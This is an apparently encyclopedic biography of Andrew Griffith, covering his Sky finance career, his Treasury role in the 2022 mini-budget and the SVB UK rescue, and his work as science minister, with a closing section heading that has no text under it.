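# Andrew Griffith: Sky executive, UK science minister and shadow chancellor

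## From Sky's finance department to Parliament and Downing Street, 1999–2022

Andrew Griffith (born 23 February 1971) is a British Conservative politician who spent twenty years at the broadcaster Sky, eleven of them as its finance chief. He has been the MP for Arundel and South Downs, a rural constituency in West Sussex, since December 2019. Since 31 August 2026 he has been Shadow Chancellor of the Exchequer, the opposition's lead spokesman on tax, public spending and the economy. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, appointed him in a reshuffle to replace Sir Mel Stride, as Lynch (2026) reported in *Kemi Badenoch replaces top Tory economic team in shadow Cabinet reshuffle*. By early October he was promising to cut regulation on construction, supermarkets and nuclear energy, according to Alencar (2026) in *Griffith pledges 'most ambitious deregulation project' in generation*.

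British government has several grades of minister, and Griffith has risen through most of them. A Secretary of State runs a department and sits in the cabinet. The next rank is Minister of State, followed by Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, whose equivalent in the Cabinet Office is Parliamentary Secretary. The Treasury keeps its own older titles. Under the Chancellor, the Financial Secretary ranks above the Economic Secretary, the junior minister for banks and financial services, whom the press often calls the City minister. A parliamentary private secretary is an MP who acts as a minister's unpaid aide and go-between with other MPs and, despite the name, is not a minister.

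The shadow cabinet is the opposition's counterpart to the cabinet. Its members are senior MPs and peers who each oppose one government department. They question ministers and propose alternatives but have no executive power. Griffith has held three shadow cabinet posts and five ministerial ones, though he has never been a Secretary of State. The government's biography page, *Andrew Griffith MP*, lists the dates of his ministerial posts.

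| Dates | Post | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2019 | Sky: finance roles, chief financial officer from April 2008, also chief operating officer from March 2016 | Business |
| 2014–2019 | Just Eat: non-executive director, and chairman for a year | Business |
| July–December 2019 | Chief business adviser to Boris Johnson | Adviser |
| Since 12 December 2019 | MP for Arundel and South Downs | Parliament |
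| November 2020–November 2021 | Net Zero Business Champion | Government appointment |
| September–December 2021 | Adviser on Sustainable Infrastructure Investment | Government appointment |
| 17 September 2021–3 February 2022 | Parliamentary private secretary to Johnson | MP's aide role |
| 3 February–8 July 2022 | Minister for Policy and head of the Number 10 Policy Unit | Parliamentary Secretary |
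| 8 July–7 September 2022 | Exports minister, Department for International Trade | Parliamentary Under-Secretary |
| 7 September–27 October 2022 | Financial Secretary to the Treasury | Treasury minister |
| 27 October 2022–13 November 2023 | Economic Secretary to the Treasury | Treasury minister |
| 13 November 2023–5 July 2024 | Minister for Science, Research and Innovation | Minister of State |
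| 8 July–5 November 2024 | Shadow Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary | Shadow cabinet |
| 5 November 2024–31 August 2026 | Shadow Business and Trade Secretary | Shadow cabinet |
| Since 31 August 2026 | Shadow Chancellor of the Exchequer | Shadow cabinet |

### Finance chief at Sky

Griffith grew up in Bromley, in south-east London, the eldest of three brothers, and went to a state comprehensive school in Sidcup. He read law at the University of Nottingham. Billen, who interviewed him for the Royal Television Society in 2017, gives his birth year as 1972 and writes that Griffith soon realised a solicitor's life would be little like the academic subject. In 1992 he became a trainee at Coopers & Lybrand Deloitte, a forerunner of the accountancy firm PwC, and he qualified as a chartered accountant in 1996. He then spent three years at the investment bank Rothschild, advising media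 and telecoms companies.

Griffith joined Sky in 1999 as a financial analyst. The company, then formally called British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB), had just over three million customers and was switching its satellite service from analogue to digital. In April 2008 he succeeded Jeremy Darroch as chief financial officer when Darroch became chief executive (Satellite Today, *BSkyB Appoints New CFO*, 2008). Griffith was then the youngest finance director in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies on the London stock market.

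Griffith wanted his finance department to do more than handle Sky's accounts, budgets, borrowing and dealings with investors. Financial Director's *The FD Interview* (2011) describes a team of about 400, whose members he sent to visit customers at home, listen in on the phone lines and attend studio screenings in Los Angeles of programmes that Sky might buy. His main example of the benefit was high-definition television. He said finance staff worked out early that each HD customer would pay £10 more, so they pressed the company to spend heavily on winning them. The share of Sky customers who took HD rose from 5% in 2007 to 35% in 2010. His analysts also found that customers increasingly used only the HD cable of the three supplied with every set-top box, and Sky stopped sending the other two.

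These are Griffith's own accounts of his team's successes, and the magazine asked how much of Sky's growth finance could claim. The company's filings confirm the strategy but not finance's share of the credit. Finance may well have made the case for the strategy, but many other people carried it out. BSkyB's *Form 20-F* (2009), its annual report to American regulators, put HD at the centre of the company's plans. In January 2009 Sky cut the price of an HD box to £49, partly by passing on savings from its purchase of the box-maker Amstrad, and took on about 1,000 people to install and service the equipment. HD customers more than doubled that year, to 1.3 million.

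In March 2016 Sky made Griffith chief operating officer in addition to chief financial officer. The company's stated reason, according to Advanced Television's *Sky CFO Griffiths adds COO role* (2016), was the complexity of an enlarged business, which by then stretched to Italy, Germany and Austria. His role leaned more towards planning and sales than the day-to-day management usual for a chief operating officer. The Royal Television Society's short biography, *Andrew Griffith*, lists his responsibilities as the group's overall growth plans and its advertising businesses across Europe, which included AdSmart, a system that shows different commercials to different households. He had overseen Sky's advertising business since 2012.

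### Did Sky's revenue triple?

Profiles of Griffith often cite the growth in Sky's revenue during his time as an executive there. It "almost tripled", according to City AM's *'Blunt, unsociable and very smart'*, which appeared when he joined the Treasury, and "nearly tripled", according to Spear's' *Andrew Griffith*. The claim can be checked against the company's results.

| Year to 30 June | Group revenue | Revenue from the UK and Ireland |
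|---|---|---|
| 2008 | £4.95bn | £4.95bn |
| 2009 | £5.32bn | £5.32bn |
| 2012 | £6.79bn | £6.79bn |
| 2015 | £11.28bn | £7.82bn |
| 2018 | £13.59bn | £8.93bn |

World Screen's *Sky Reports Loss for Fiscal '08* (2008) gives group revenue for the financial year in which Griffith took over the finance job. The audited accounts in Comcast's *Form 8-K/A* (2018) give it for the last full year before Sky changed hands. Revenue grew to 2.7 times its earlier level between those years, so "nearly tripled" fairly describes the group's growth.

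It poorly reflects how much more Sky sold to its existing market, because in November 2014 the company bought Sky Italia and Sky Deutschland, sister businesses that Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox controlled. Display Daily's *Sky Result 29/07/15* (2015) shows that reported revenue rose from £7.45 billion to £9.99 billion in one year, even though it included the new businesses for only part of that year. The £11.28 billion in the table includes them for all twelve months. Telecompaper's *Sky adds 96,000 UK broadband customers in Q4* (2015) gives the home market's share of that total as £7.82 billion.

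Sky's revenue in the UK and Ireland rose by about 80% over the ten years, or roughly 6% a year before adjusting for inflation. That was good, steady growth through a recession and the arrival of Netflix. But the UK and Ireland contributed only about £4 billion of the £8.6 billion that Sky added to its annual revenue. The rest came from the Italian and German companies it bought, including any growth after the purchase. Large acquisitions are partly a finance chief's work, so Griffith can take some credit for that revenue, though not the same kind as for winning customers.

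Sky's profits are harder to judge. BSkyB's *Results for the twelve months ended 30 June 2012* (2012) reported an operating profit of £1.243 billion. Six years later, operating profit was £1.034 billion on twice the revenue. Over the same period, statutory earnings per share, which accounting rules require companies to report, fell from 52.6 pence to 47.5 pence. Sky's preferred measure, which leaves out certain items, rose from 50.8 pence to the 67.3 pence reported in DirectorsTalk's *Sky PLC Excellent financial and operating results* (2018). Football was one of the pressures on profit. Billen notes that Sky had to find an extra £629 million for Premier League rights in a single year, and that profit fell by only £97 million because revenue grew and the company held down other costs.

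### The Comcast takeover and Just Eat

Murdoch's companies had long owned 39% of Sky and wanted the rest. News Corporation was making the first bid when Financial Director interviewed Griffith in 2011. He declined to discuss the bid, which collapsed that year. Fox tried again with an offer worth £11.7 billion, and the American cable company Comcast made a rival bid.

The Takeover Panel, which polices British mergers, settled the contest for Sky by auction in September 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that each side sent its bids to an encrypted site that the Panel managed, then confirmed them over an open phone line. Comcast's standing offer of £14.75 a share was below Sky's Friday close of £15.85, so it had to bid higher. Griffith waited at Sky's headquarters in Isleworth with Darroch, the deputy chairman Martin Gilbert and a party of bankers and lawyers. After Comcast won, Fox agreed to sell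 its 39% stake, which took Comcast past 75% of the shares, according to City AM's *James Murdoch quits Sky as Comcast officially confirms takeover of media titan*. Comcast dates its control of Sky from 9 October 2018.

Griffith received about £17 million, according to Advanced Television's *Darroch makes £37m on Comcast deal* (2018). BNN Bloomberg had earlier reported £3.7 million. The most likely explanation is that the smaller figure covered shares he already owned, while the larger one also included awards under company share schemes that Comcast bought out. Much of the windfall came from the bidding war, which had nearly doubled Sky's market value within a year.

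While at Sky, Griffith also joined the board of Just Eat, the online takeaway-ordering company, in 2014 as senior non-executive director, an outside member who oversees the managers. In 2017 the chairman left because of poor health and the chief executive stepped down, while the competition regulator was examining Just Eat's purchase of a rival, Hungryhouse. Griffith became chairman on top of his two jobs at Sky. According to FIX Trading Community's *Andrew Griffith MP*, he held the post for a year. The Sunday Times gave him an award in 2018 for his work as a non-executive director at Just Eat.

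### Corby, the house loan and a safe seat

Griffith was interested in politics before he joined Sky. Hunt (2026), in *My FTSE 100 experience means I know how to balance the books*, recalls that at 26 he told Tony Blair from the audience of the BBC's *Question Time* that Labour had changed its marketing but not its policies. He stood for Parliament in 2001 and 2005 in Corby, a Labour-held seat in Northamptonshire. He came second to Labour's Phil Hope both times, with 37.2% and then 40% of the vote. He did not stand again until 2019. In the meantime he chaired the advisory board of the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank close to the Conservatives.

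Griffith returned to politics through Boris Johnson. In the last days of the Conservative leadership contest of July 2019, Johnson's team used Griffith's £9.5 million house in Westminster as its base, and Johnson met allies there to plan his first hundred days in office. Cowburn's *Boris Johnson appoints Sky senior executive as business adviser* reported that Griffith's appointment came only days after the loan of the house became public. Labour said the public could fairly conclude that "Johnson's friends can buy influence with the new administration". Griffith's job was to manage relations between Downing Street and business, which was awkward because Johnson was ready to leave the European Union without a deal. He gave up good prospects at Sky to take it. Broadcast's *New prime minister hires Andrew Griffith as chief business advisor* noted that people in the industry had tipped him as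 a future chief executive of the company.

Before the end of the year, the Conservatives had also selected him as their candidate for Arundel and South Downs, which the party had held since the seat was created in 1997. Some Conservatives resented his selection. A former minister told City AM that Griffith had "basically bought his way in" to the parliamentary party and had been trading on the loan of the house ever since.

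The loan, the Downing Street job and the safe seat all came within about five months. The charge that the loan led to the seat rests on one unnamed critic, who did not explain how the party made its choice. Griffith's defenders can point out that he had already fought two elections in a Labour seat, long before Johnson had anything to give him, and that eleven years as finance chief of a FTSE 100 company made him an obvious candidate to advise any Conservative prime minister on business. He makes a version of this argument himself, telling Hunt that his years in the private sector taught him how to deliver a budget. His business experience explains the adviser's job better than it explains the constituency, since many qualified people never get a seat that safe, and working beside the prime minister probably helped.

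Griffith won Arundel and South Downs in December 2019 with 35,566 votes (57.9%) and a majority of 22,521 over the Liberal Democrats. In July 2024, as the Conservatives lost power nationally, he held the seat with 22,001 votes (40.2%) and a majority of 12,134. The constituency's boundaries changed between the two elections. On the 2024 boundaries, the Conservative share in 2019 would have been about 60.4%, which makes the fall 20 points instead of just under 18. Almost 60% of voters chose another candidate in 2024, but Griffith kept his majority because they were divided among several parties. The Liberal Democrats took 18.0%, Labour 17.9%, Reform UK 13.5% and the Greens 10.1%.

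### Working for Johnson

Griffith gave up the adviser's post on entering Parliament, but Johnson continued to give him roles. In November 2020 he became the UK's Net Zero Business Champion. "Net zero" means cutting greenhouse gas emissions until the country removes as much from the air as it emits, which Britain aims to do by 2050. His job was to encourage companies to draw up plans for reaching that target ahead of COP26, the United Nations climate summit held in Glasgow in November 2021. In late 2021 he spent a few months advising on sustainable infrastructure investment. The official biography gives dates for both roles but no results, so it is hard to judge how much he achieved.

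In November 2020 the government also appointed him to a panel advising on the future of public service broadcasting, sixteen months after he left Sky, the BBC's largest commercial rival. He founded a parliamentary group on dark skies and co-chaired it with Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal.

From September 2021 he was one of Johnson's two parliamentary private secretaries, alongside Sarah Dines. They carry backbenchers' complaints to the prime minister and the prime minister's wishes back to them, largely in private conversations that leave few traces. He was promoted on 3 February 2022, when Munira Mirza resigned as head of the Number 10 Policy Unit, which develops policy for the prime minister and presses departments to carry it out. Griffith replaced her, with the rank of junior minister in the Cabinet Office. A former Downing Street aide told City AM that he worked hard, brought a "private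 sector mentality" and "knew how to make policy both political and doable", but did not name a policy. Other Conservatives were less complimentary. One called him "unsociable", and an MP said that few colleagues would have a nice word for him.

Griffith stayed loyal as Johnson's position crumbled, and announced his support before the confidence vote of 6 June 2022. A month later Johnson agreed to resign, and on 8 July Griffith became exports minister at the Department for International Trade in the caretaker government. His two months there were too short to have much effect on trade. A senior official said he had been "super engaged" and that the department was sorry to lose him. On 7 September Liz Truss, the new prime minister, moved him to the Treasury.

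## The Treasury: the 2022 mini-budget and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank UK

Griffith spent fourteen months at the Treasury, and his job hardly changed in that time. Truss made him Financial Secretary, a post that usually covers tax, but gave him the City brief instead, as Investment Week's *Andrew Griffith appointed city minister to see out UK financial reforms* reported. The brief included finishing the government's post-Brexit rewriting of financial rules. When Rishi Sunak succeeded Truss in October 2022, Griffith became Economic Secretary and kept the same brief, according to City AM's *Andrew Griffith reappointed as City minister by Sunak*. His lack of a tax brief matters to the argument about the mini-budget, which was mostly about tax.

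### The mini-budget

Kwasi Kwarteng, Truss's Chancellor, delivered the mini-budget on 23 September 2022, sixteen days after Griffith arrived at the Treasury. Kwarteng announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year but no spending cuts or tax rises to pay for them, so he would have to borrow. The tax cuts came on top of a large subsidy for energy bills.

| Subject | What Kwarteng announced | What became of it |
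|---|---|---|
| Corporation tax | No rise from 19% to 25% | Truss restored the rise on 14 October |
| Top rate of income tax | Abolition of the 45% rate | Kwarteng gave it up on 3 October |
| Basic rate of income tax | A cut from 20% to 19% in April 2023 | Jeremy Hunt, the next Chancellor, cancelled it on 17 October |
| National Insurance | Reversal of that year's 1.25-point rise | Survived |
| Stamp duty on house purchases | A higher threshold before buyers pay | Survived, but Jeremy Hunt later made it temporary |
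| Bankers' bonuses | An end to the legal cap | Survived; the cap ended in October 2023 |

The government borrows by selling bonds, known as gilts, which pay a fixed rate of interest. When investors sell gilts, the price falls and the yield rises. The yield is the return a new buyer gets, which is roughly what the government must pay to borrow more. Investors sold heavily after 23 September, and the pound fell to a record low. Kwarteng had published no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that checks the government's figures. He had also sacked Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior civil servant. Most of the measures would not take effect until the following March, and the Institute for Government's *Kwarteng and Truss show the perils of disregarding economic institutions* argued that he could therefore have waited for a full budget in November.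 City AM's *Kwarteng was warned by Treasury boffins about market reaction to mini-Budget* reported that Beth Russell, another senior Treasury official, later told MPs she had warned him that borrowing on this scale could alarm the markets.

The fall in gilt prices then hit pension funds. Many had borrowed against their gilts to buy more, an approach called liability-driven investment (LDI). As prices dropped, their lenders demanded more security. The funds sold gilts to raise the cash, which pushed prices down again and led to further demands. The Bank of England stopped this cycle on 28 September by offering to buy long-dated gilts, and ended its purchases on 14 October. Both dates fall in Griffith's seven weeks as Financial Secretary, although some biographies place the crisis in his time as Economic Secretary.

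The government retreated over three weeks. Conservative backbenchers threatened to block the abolition of the 45% rate, and Truss and Kwarteng held an emergency meeting with the head of the OBR. One government adviser compared it to "trying to read the manual after you've broken the thing", according to ConservativeHome's *The Truss government revisited days twenty five and twenty six* (2023). ConservativeHome's *The Truss government revisited day thirty eight* (2023) recounts that by 13 October Simon Case, the head of the civil service, and James Bowler, Scholar's successor, were telling Truss to give way on corporation tax as well. She did so the next day and sacked Kwarteng. Jeremy Hunt replaced him and cancelled most of what remained, and by 17 October about £32 billion of the £45 billion had gone. Truss announced her resignation three days later.

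### Griffith's part in it

The charge that Griffith designed the mini-budget became prominent when he was promoted to Shadow Chancellor in 2026. Barber (2026) made it in the headline of a piece for the left-wing site Left Foot Forward, *Kemi Badenoch’s appoints architect of Liz Truss’ disastrous mini-budget*. DeSmog's *Tory Shadow Chancellor Andrew Griffith’s MAGA Network* (2026) repeated that he had helped to draft the package. Robert Jenrick of Reform UK said Griffith "co-authored" it, as City AM's *Badenoch bets on experience* reported. None of the three cited a document, meeting or witness as evidence.

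Griffith denies it. He told City AM that he was a new junior minister responsible for financial regulation and "wasn't sighted on the Budget" until it had gone to print the night before. He added that "clearly mistakes were made". This is a politician's account of an embarrassing episode, given four years later, but a record from the time supports part of it. On 11 October 2022, with Kwarteng still in office, Griffith gave evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, chaired by Mel Stride, whom he would replace as Shadow Chancellor four years later. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) shows Stride pressing him on the missing OBR forecast and the sacking of Scholar. Griffith replied that he was "not party" to decisions about individuals and that some of the other matters lay outside his responsibilities. When Emma Hardy, a Labour MP, asked about the loan charge, a disputed tax on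 people whose employers had paid them through loans, he said it was the responsibility of Richard Fuller, then the Economic Secretary.

The end of the bonus cap fell within Griffith's City brief, and newspapers had reported the plan a week before the mini-budget. This doesn't contradict his account, since he could have known about that measure without having seen the tax cuts, but it suggests that "not sighted" describes the package as a whole better than every item in it.

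Griffith defended the package. On 28 September, the day the Bank of England stepped in, he told a broadcaster that "we think they're the right plans" because they would make the economy competitive. Barber notes that he also pointed to the war in Ukraine and said interest rates were rising in every major economy. Rates were rising elsewhere, but that does not explain why gilts fell so sharply in the days after 23 September.

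According to second-hand reports of Sir Anthony Seldon's book *Truss at 10*, Griffith favoured more caution. This is hard to reconcile with his own account that he first saw the package the night before it was announced, which would have left him no time to argue for a milder one. He might have urged caution earlier, about the general direction, or later, about the retreat.

Truss had planned her programme during the leadership contest at Chevening, a country house in Kent. Seldon's account of those meetings is disputed. The former minister John Redwood (2024), in *Anthony Seldon book "Truss at 10"*, denies the book's claim that he left the team for financial reasons and that Chris Philp, later the Treasury's second-ranking minister, took his place. He says Philp was already there when he arrived. The economist Julian Jessop recalls briefing Truss's team with the economists Gerard Lyons and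 Andrew Lilico. Nobody has yet named Griffith among those involved in the planning. On this evidence, calling him an "architect" of the programme is wrong, or at least unproven. As a Treasury minister, he promoted the policy in public while it was failing, and his critics would have a stronger case if they said that.

### The weekend of 10–13 March 2023

Five months later Griffith faced a financial emergency that did fall within his brief. On Friday 10 March 2023, American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that specialised in technology start-ups. Its customers had withdrawn money so fast that it had to sell assets at a loss to pay them, as the Bank of England's *What happened to Silicon Valley Bank UK?* explains. It was the largest American bank to fail since 2008.

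Its British subsidiary, SVB UK, was healthier, with enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do) and cash to meet withdrawals. Regulators had made it convert from a branch into a separate company the previous summer. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told MPs that a branch would have been far harder to deal with, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). But customers did not trust a bank whose parent was failing, and they withdrew £2.9 billion on the Friday, about 30% of its deposits.

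That night the Bank of England announced that it would put SVB UK into insolvency by Sunday evening unless new information changed its decision. Depositors would then have received the insured part of their money, up to £85,000 each, within seven days, and waited for the rest while administrators sold the bank's assets. Bailey thought they had a very reasonable chance of eventually getting everything back. The immediate danger was the delay, because many of SVB UK's just over 3,000 customers were young companies that had no profits, kept all their cash at the bank and had wages to pay on Monday.

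City AM's *Project Yeti*, named after the Treasury's codename for the rescue, gives the fullest account of the next two days. Technology executives thought the Bank's statement made matters worse, and within hours of an appeal to founders the Treasury had received 500 emails describing how much money was stuck. At 5pm on Saturday Griffith chaired a roundtable that made the scale of the threat clear. Around then Jeremy Hunt told officials to prioritise a sale and prepare ways to protect depositors in case it fell through. Possible buyers included the Bank of London, OakNorth and ADQ, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

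HSBC registered its interest on Sunday morning. By seven or eight that evening it was the only serious bidder left. HSBC staff went through SVB UK's books overnight while a team at the Bank of England kept the insolvency plan ready in case the sale fell through. Griffith and Bailey were still on the phone at 4am. The parties finished the deal at about 6am, and HSBC announced it an hour later, before the stock market opened.

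HSBC paid £1 for SVB UK, a price based on a Bank of England valuation that marked down the company's assets heavily because of the emergency. Griffith told the Commons that afternoon that shareholders and creditors had borne the losses, while depositors and taxpayers had lost nothing. His description suggests that more parties lost money than actually did. Sir Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that the American parent owned all of SVB UK's capital, so most of the loss fell on a company that had already failed.

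### The Bank, Jeremy Hunt and Griffith

Griffith, who announced the rescue to MPs, seems to have had a useful but limited role as a co-ordinator. The Banking Act 2009 gives the Bank of England the power to transfer a failing bank to a buyer, after consulting the Treasury. Ramsden told the committee that the Bank chooses the method unless public money is at risk, in which case the Treasury leads. The Bank ran the process, valued SVB UK and carried out the transfer. The Chancellor set the government's preference for a sale, spoke to potential buyers himself and kept Sunak informed. Griffith gathered evidence from the industry, took part in the negotiations and put the necessary legislation through Parliament. Danny Kruger, a Conservative colleague, praised his "exemplary orchestration" of the people involved.

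Ministers and the Bank also explained the sale differently. Griffith presented it as a decision to protect technology and life sciences companies, and Jeremy Hunt said he had kept his promise to look after the sector, according to PoliticsHome's *Treasury Made Early Hours Scramble To Avert Tech Crisis*. Bailey said the sector had not been the deciding factor, and that the Bank would always rather sell a failing bank than close it, whoever its customers were. It had announced insolvency first because it could guarantee completing that over a weekend, but could not guarantee finding a buyer. Each account may accurately describe the speaker's own reasons, but Bailey's implies that the Bank would have taken HSBC's offer without political pressure.

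MPs of all parties welcomed the outcome. Most of their questions in the House of Commons' *Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) were about how the bank had got into trouble. Tulip Siddiq, for Labour, asked what officials had thought of a bank that relied on large deposits from a small group of companies, and called for a review of the risks from rising interest rates. Griffith answered that there were always lessons to learn but "the system has worked as intended". Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, asked how healthy the Bank of England had thought SVB UK was before that weekend, and Griffith said he could not answer for the Bank. Alison McGovern, a Labour MP, found Griffith's statement "a bit long on self-congratulation and a bit short on explanation". Griffith declined when Kruger asked him to guarantee that taxpayers would never have to rescue a bank.

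His claim about the system was right about the procedures for handling a failed bank but too generous about the rules meant to keep a bank from running short of cash. Two weeks later Sam Woods, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, said regulators should look again at how fast they assume depositors will withdraw their money. Customers can now move money in seconds, and news of trouble spreads through private messaging groups.

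### A hole in the ring-fence

The Treasury did have one important decision of its own to make that weekend. Since the 2008 crisis, Britain has required its largest banking groups to keep retail banking in a legally separate company from investment banking, to protect ordinary people's accounts from losses on riskier business. This rule, called ring-fencing, then applied to groups with more than £25 billion of retail deposits. HSBC wanted to place SVB UK under its ring-fenced bank. But much of SVB UK's lending was to venture capital funds, to tide them over until their investors paid in the money they had promised, and ring-fenced banks may not normally make such loans.

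Existing law already gave a bank rescued in this way four years before the ring-fencing rules applied to it, but HSBC needed two further concessions. The immediate one was permission for HSBC's ring-fenced bank to lend to SVB UK on better than market terms. Griffith's department laid an order allowing this on 13 March, and HSBC used it to supply about £2 billion, as Griffith explained in Hansard's *Amendments of the Law (Resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited) Order* (2023). HSBC also would not buy SVB UK without a lasting exemption for it. Griffith had laid a draft order to provide this by 10 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The draft order limited the size of SVB UK's core deposits and the type of business it could do.

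Griffith stressed that HSBC itself stayed inside the ring-fence and that SVB UK's customers made up less than 1% of the group's, a figure he later lowered to less than 0.1%. Customer numbers understate SVB UK's relative size, because a start-up's account holds far more money than a household's. Even so, SVB UK's balance sheet was still only about 0.4% the size of HSBC's.

The harder objection was that the exemption might set a precedent. Dame Andrea Leadsom, a Conservative former City minister, suggested that the next bank offered a failing rival for £1 would expect the same treatment. Woods, who called himself a great enthusiast for ring-fencing, conceded that this might happen in another emergency, but he still thought the Treasury had made the right decision, provided that other banks could not use it to demand exemptions in normal times. When he said the Treasury had to make sure a small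 hole did not become a massive one, Siobhain McDonagh, a Labour MP, asked, "Is that not how holes normally happen?" Siddiq asked Griffith whether he planned more tinkering with the regime. He promised no tinkering but said there might be "appropriate reforms", because a badly designed ring-fence could starve small companies of capital.

### The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023

Griffith's largest piece of work at the Treasury was taking the Financial Services and Markets Bill through its detailed scrutiny and final stages in the Commons. The bill was already before Parliament when he arrived, and he told the Treasury Committee that he had "inherited" it. TheyWorkForYou's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2022) records him in the bill committee on 19 October 2022, the day before Truss resigned. The bill became law on 29 June 2023.

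The Act's main purpose was to replace the financial rules that Britain had kept from the European Union. It provided for their repeal, which the Treasury could carry out piece by piece, and British regulators could then write their own rules where they were still needed. Griffith said he did not want to diverge from Europe "for its own sake". The Act also gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers, a duty to protect access to cash. It made it possible to regulate stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency, and let credit unions offer more products. It also gave people tricked into sending money to fraudsters a stronger right to repayment by the banks.

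Two of Griffith's positions changed. McDonagh told him that people in a poor part of her constituency paid £1.99 to withdraw £10, and asked him to guarantee free access to cash. He agreed about access but would not commit to the word "free" because he feared unintended consequences. The government later added protection for free withdrawals from personal accounts.

He also defended a plan to let ministers order regulators to change their rules, which he called a "safety valve" for rare questions of public policy. His example was whether insurers should be able to use genetic predictions of disease. Stride and Rushanara Ali, a Labour member, asked him how Parliament would control the power and what "significant public interest" would mean. He could not tell them because officials had not yet drafted the clause. The government abandoned the idea in November 2022.

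The most contested change that survived was a new objective for the FCA and the PRA, which must now try to help the economy grow and keep Britain internationally competitive, particularly in financial services. The objective is secondary, so regulators may pursue it only in ways compatible with their main duties, such as keeping banks sound and protecting consumers. Supporters saw it as a correction to a system that punished regulators for failures but never for excessive caution. Finance makes up more than a tenth of the economy by Griffith's figure, and rules that drive business abroad also have an economic cost.

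Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative who had built a business through two recessions, feared a "race to the bottom", in which countries compete for banks by weakening their rules. He blamed light-touch regulation for the 2008 crash and reminded Griffith of Bailey's view that Britain had tried a competitiveness objective before and it had not ended well. Hollinrake said five years of 2.5% growth were not worth a 6% contraction afterwards. Griffith refused to discuss "fragments of quotes". He defended the objective by citing the clause's wording, which makes it "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", and said regulators would decide which standards were relevant.

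The wording Griffith relied on guards against rules far below those of other rich countries, but it does much less to protect rules that are deliberately stricter. SVB UK was fit to sell partly because the PRA had made it hold capital against the risk of rising interest rates, which American regulators had treated more leniently at its parent. Ring-fencing is a British rule that goes beyond what international standards require, so the wording does not protect it.

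## Science minister, November 2023 to July 2024

Griffith moved from the Treasury to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that February, on 13 November 2023. He replaced George Freeman, who had resigned, as Minister of State for Science, Research and Innovation. In his first comments on the job, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Andrew Griffith named new UK science minister* (2023), he said he hoped to build on his work as City minister "to unleash capital" for new technology.

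Freeman had held the job twice, and scientists liked him. d'Angelo (2023) credited him with "unmatched dedication to the brief" in *A shuffle of the Science Minister deck*, written for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research. The campaign's director, Sarah Main, politely welcomed Griffith, saying in comments collected by the Science Media Centre that his business experience would bring "a fresh perspective".

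### The science brief

The UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Research and Innovation)* lists university research, space, life sciences, quantum technology and engineering biology among Griffith's responsibilities, but not AI. He also oversaw UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most government research money, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds riskier projects.

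UKRI received nearly £9 billion a year. Total government spending on research was due to reach £20 billion in 2024–25, a record that Griffith often mentioned in the question-time answers collected in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). The government had set that target in 2021, so he inherited the money and had to defend it. He had limited control over where it went, because the research councils within UKRI choose which projects to fund. When Marco Longhi, a Conservative, complained about "woke-driven projects" at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Griffith replied that the councils must answer for their own decisions. He added that taxpayers expected life-saving medicines or groundbreaking technology in return.

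Before he arrived, the government had also agreed the terms of Britain's return to Horizon Europe, the European Union's £80 billion research programme, in which universities and companies from many countries compete for grants. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State who ran DSIT, completed the deal in Brussels on 4 December 2023, according to the UK government's *Landmark moment for scientists, researchers and businesses*.

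British membership of Horizon began in January 2024, and Griffith's main task was to get people to apply. He asked MPs to encourage companies and universities in their constituencies to bid. On 13 May Britain also joined a European supercomputing scheme. The UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* put the scheme's Horizon-funded part at £770 million over seven years.

### Animal research, space and engineering biology

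Griffith's clearest decision concerned animal testing. Responding to a debate prompted by public petitions on 19 February 2024, he announced that funding for research into alternatives to animal experiments would double from £10 million to £20 million a year, an increase he had requested from UKRI before the debate. He also promised a plan by the summer to speed up the use of these alternatives, and restarted a survey of public attitudes that had lapsed during the pandemic. The transcript is in Parallel Parliament's *Hospitality Sector* (2025), a collection of his speeches named after the latest one.

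The new sum was still only a thousandth of the £20 billion research budget. Griffith argued that such figures exclude useful work that nobody labels as non-animal research, such as improving medical imaging and growing human cells. George Eustice, a former environment secretary, asked why scientists were still using so many animals after such large advances in technology. Griffith had cited a 10% fall in 2022 but warned against reading too much into one year. The Home Office licenses the experiments, so he depended on it for tougher controls. He said it would raise licence fees and consider shortening licences, which typically last five years.

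On 22 May he told MPs again that the plan would come out that summer. Sunak called a general election the same afternoon, and Griffith left office on 5 July with the plan unpublished.

Space was a more natural interest for him, as he had founded the parliamentary group on dark skies and belonged to another on the space industry. In March 2024 he published the UK government's *Space Industrial Plan*, which covered civilian and military work, and signed its foreword with James Cartlidge, the defence procurement minister. The plan set out five capabilities in which the government wanted Britain to excel, so that companies would know where to invest. Griffith put government spending on space, excluding military projects and UKRI grants, at about £650 million a year, over 70% more than in 2018–19.

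He and Cartlidge later launched the National Space Operations Centre, where almost 70 civilian and military staff watch for dangers such as satellite collisions. Their departments provided £20 million for it, according to the UK government's *New roadmap for pro growth regulation in UK space sector launched*. On the same visit they presented a review of space regulation, drawn up with over 100 industry representatives. Griffith told MPs in April that he hoped to see the first space launches from European soil that year, but no rocket reached orbit from Britain in 2024.

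Three weeks after taking office, Griffith published a national vision for engineering biology, which means redesigning living things to make products such as medicines, food and fuels. It followed a public consultation that began before his appointment. The document set out six priorities, including research, skills and regulation, with a detailed plan to follow.

### Complaints about visas, universities and UKRI

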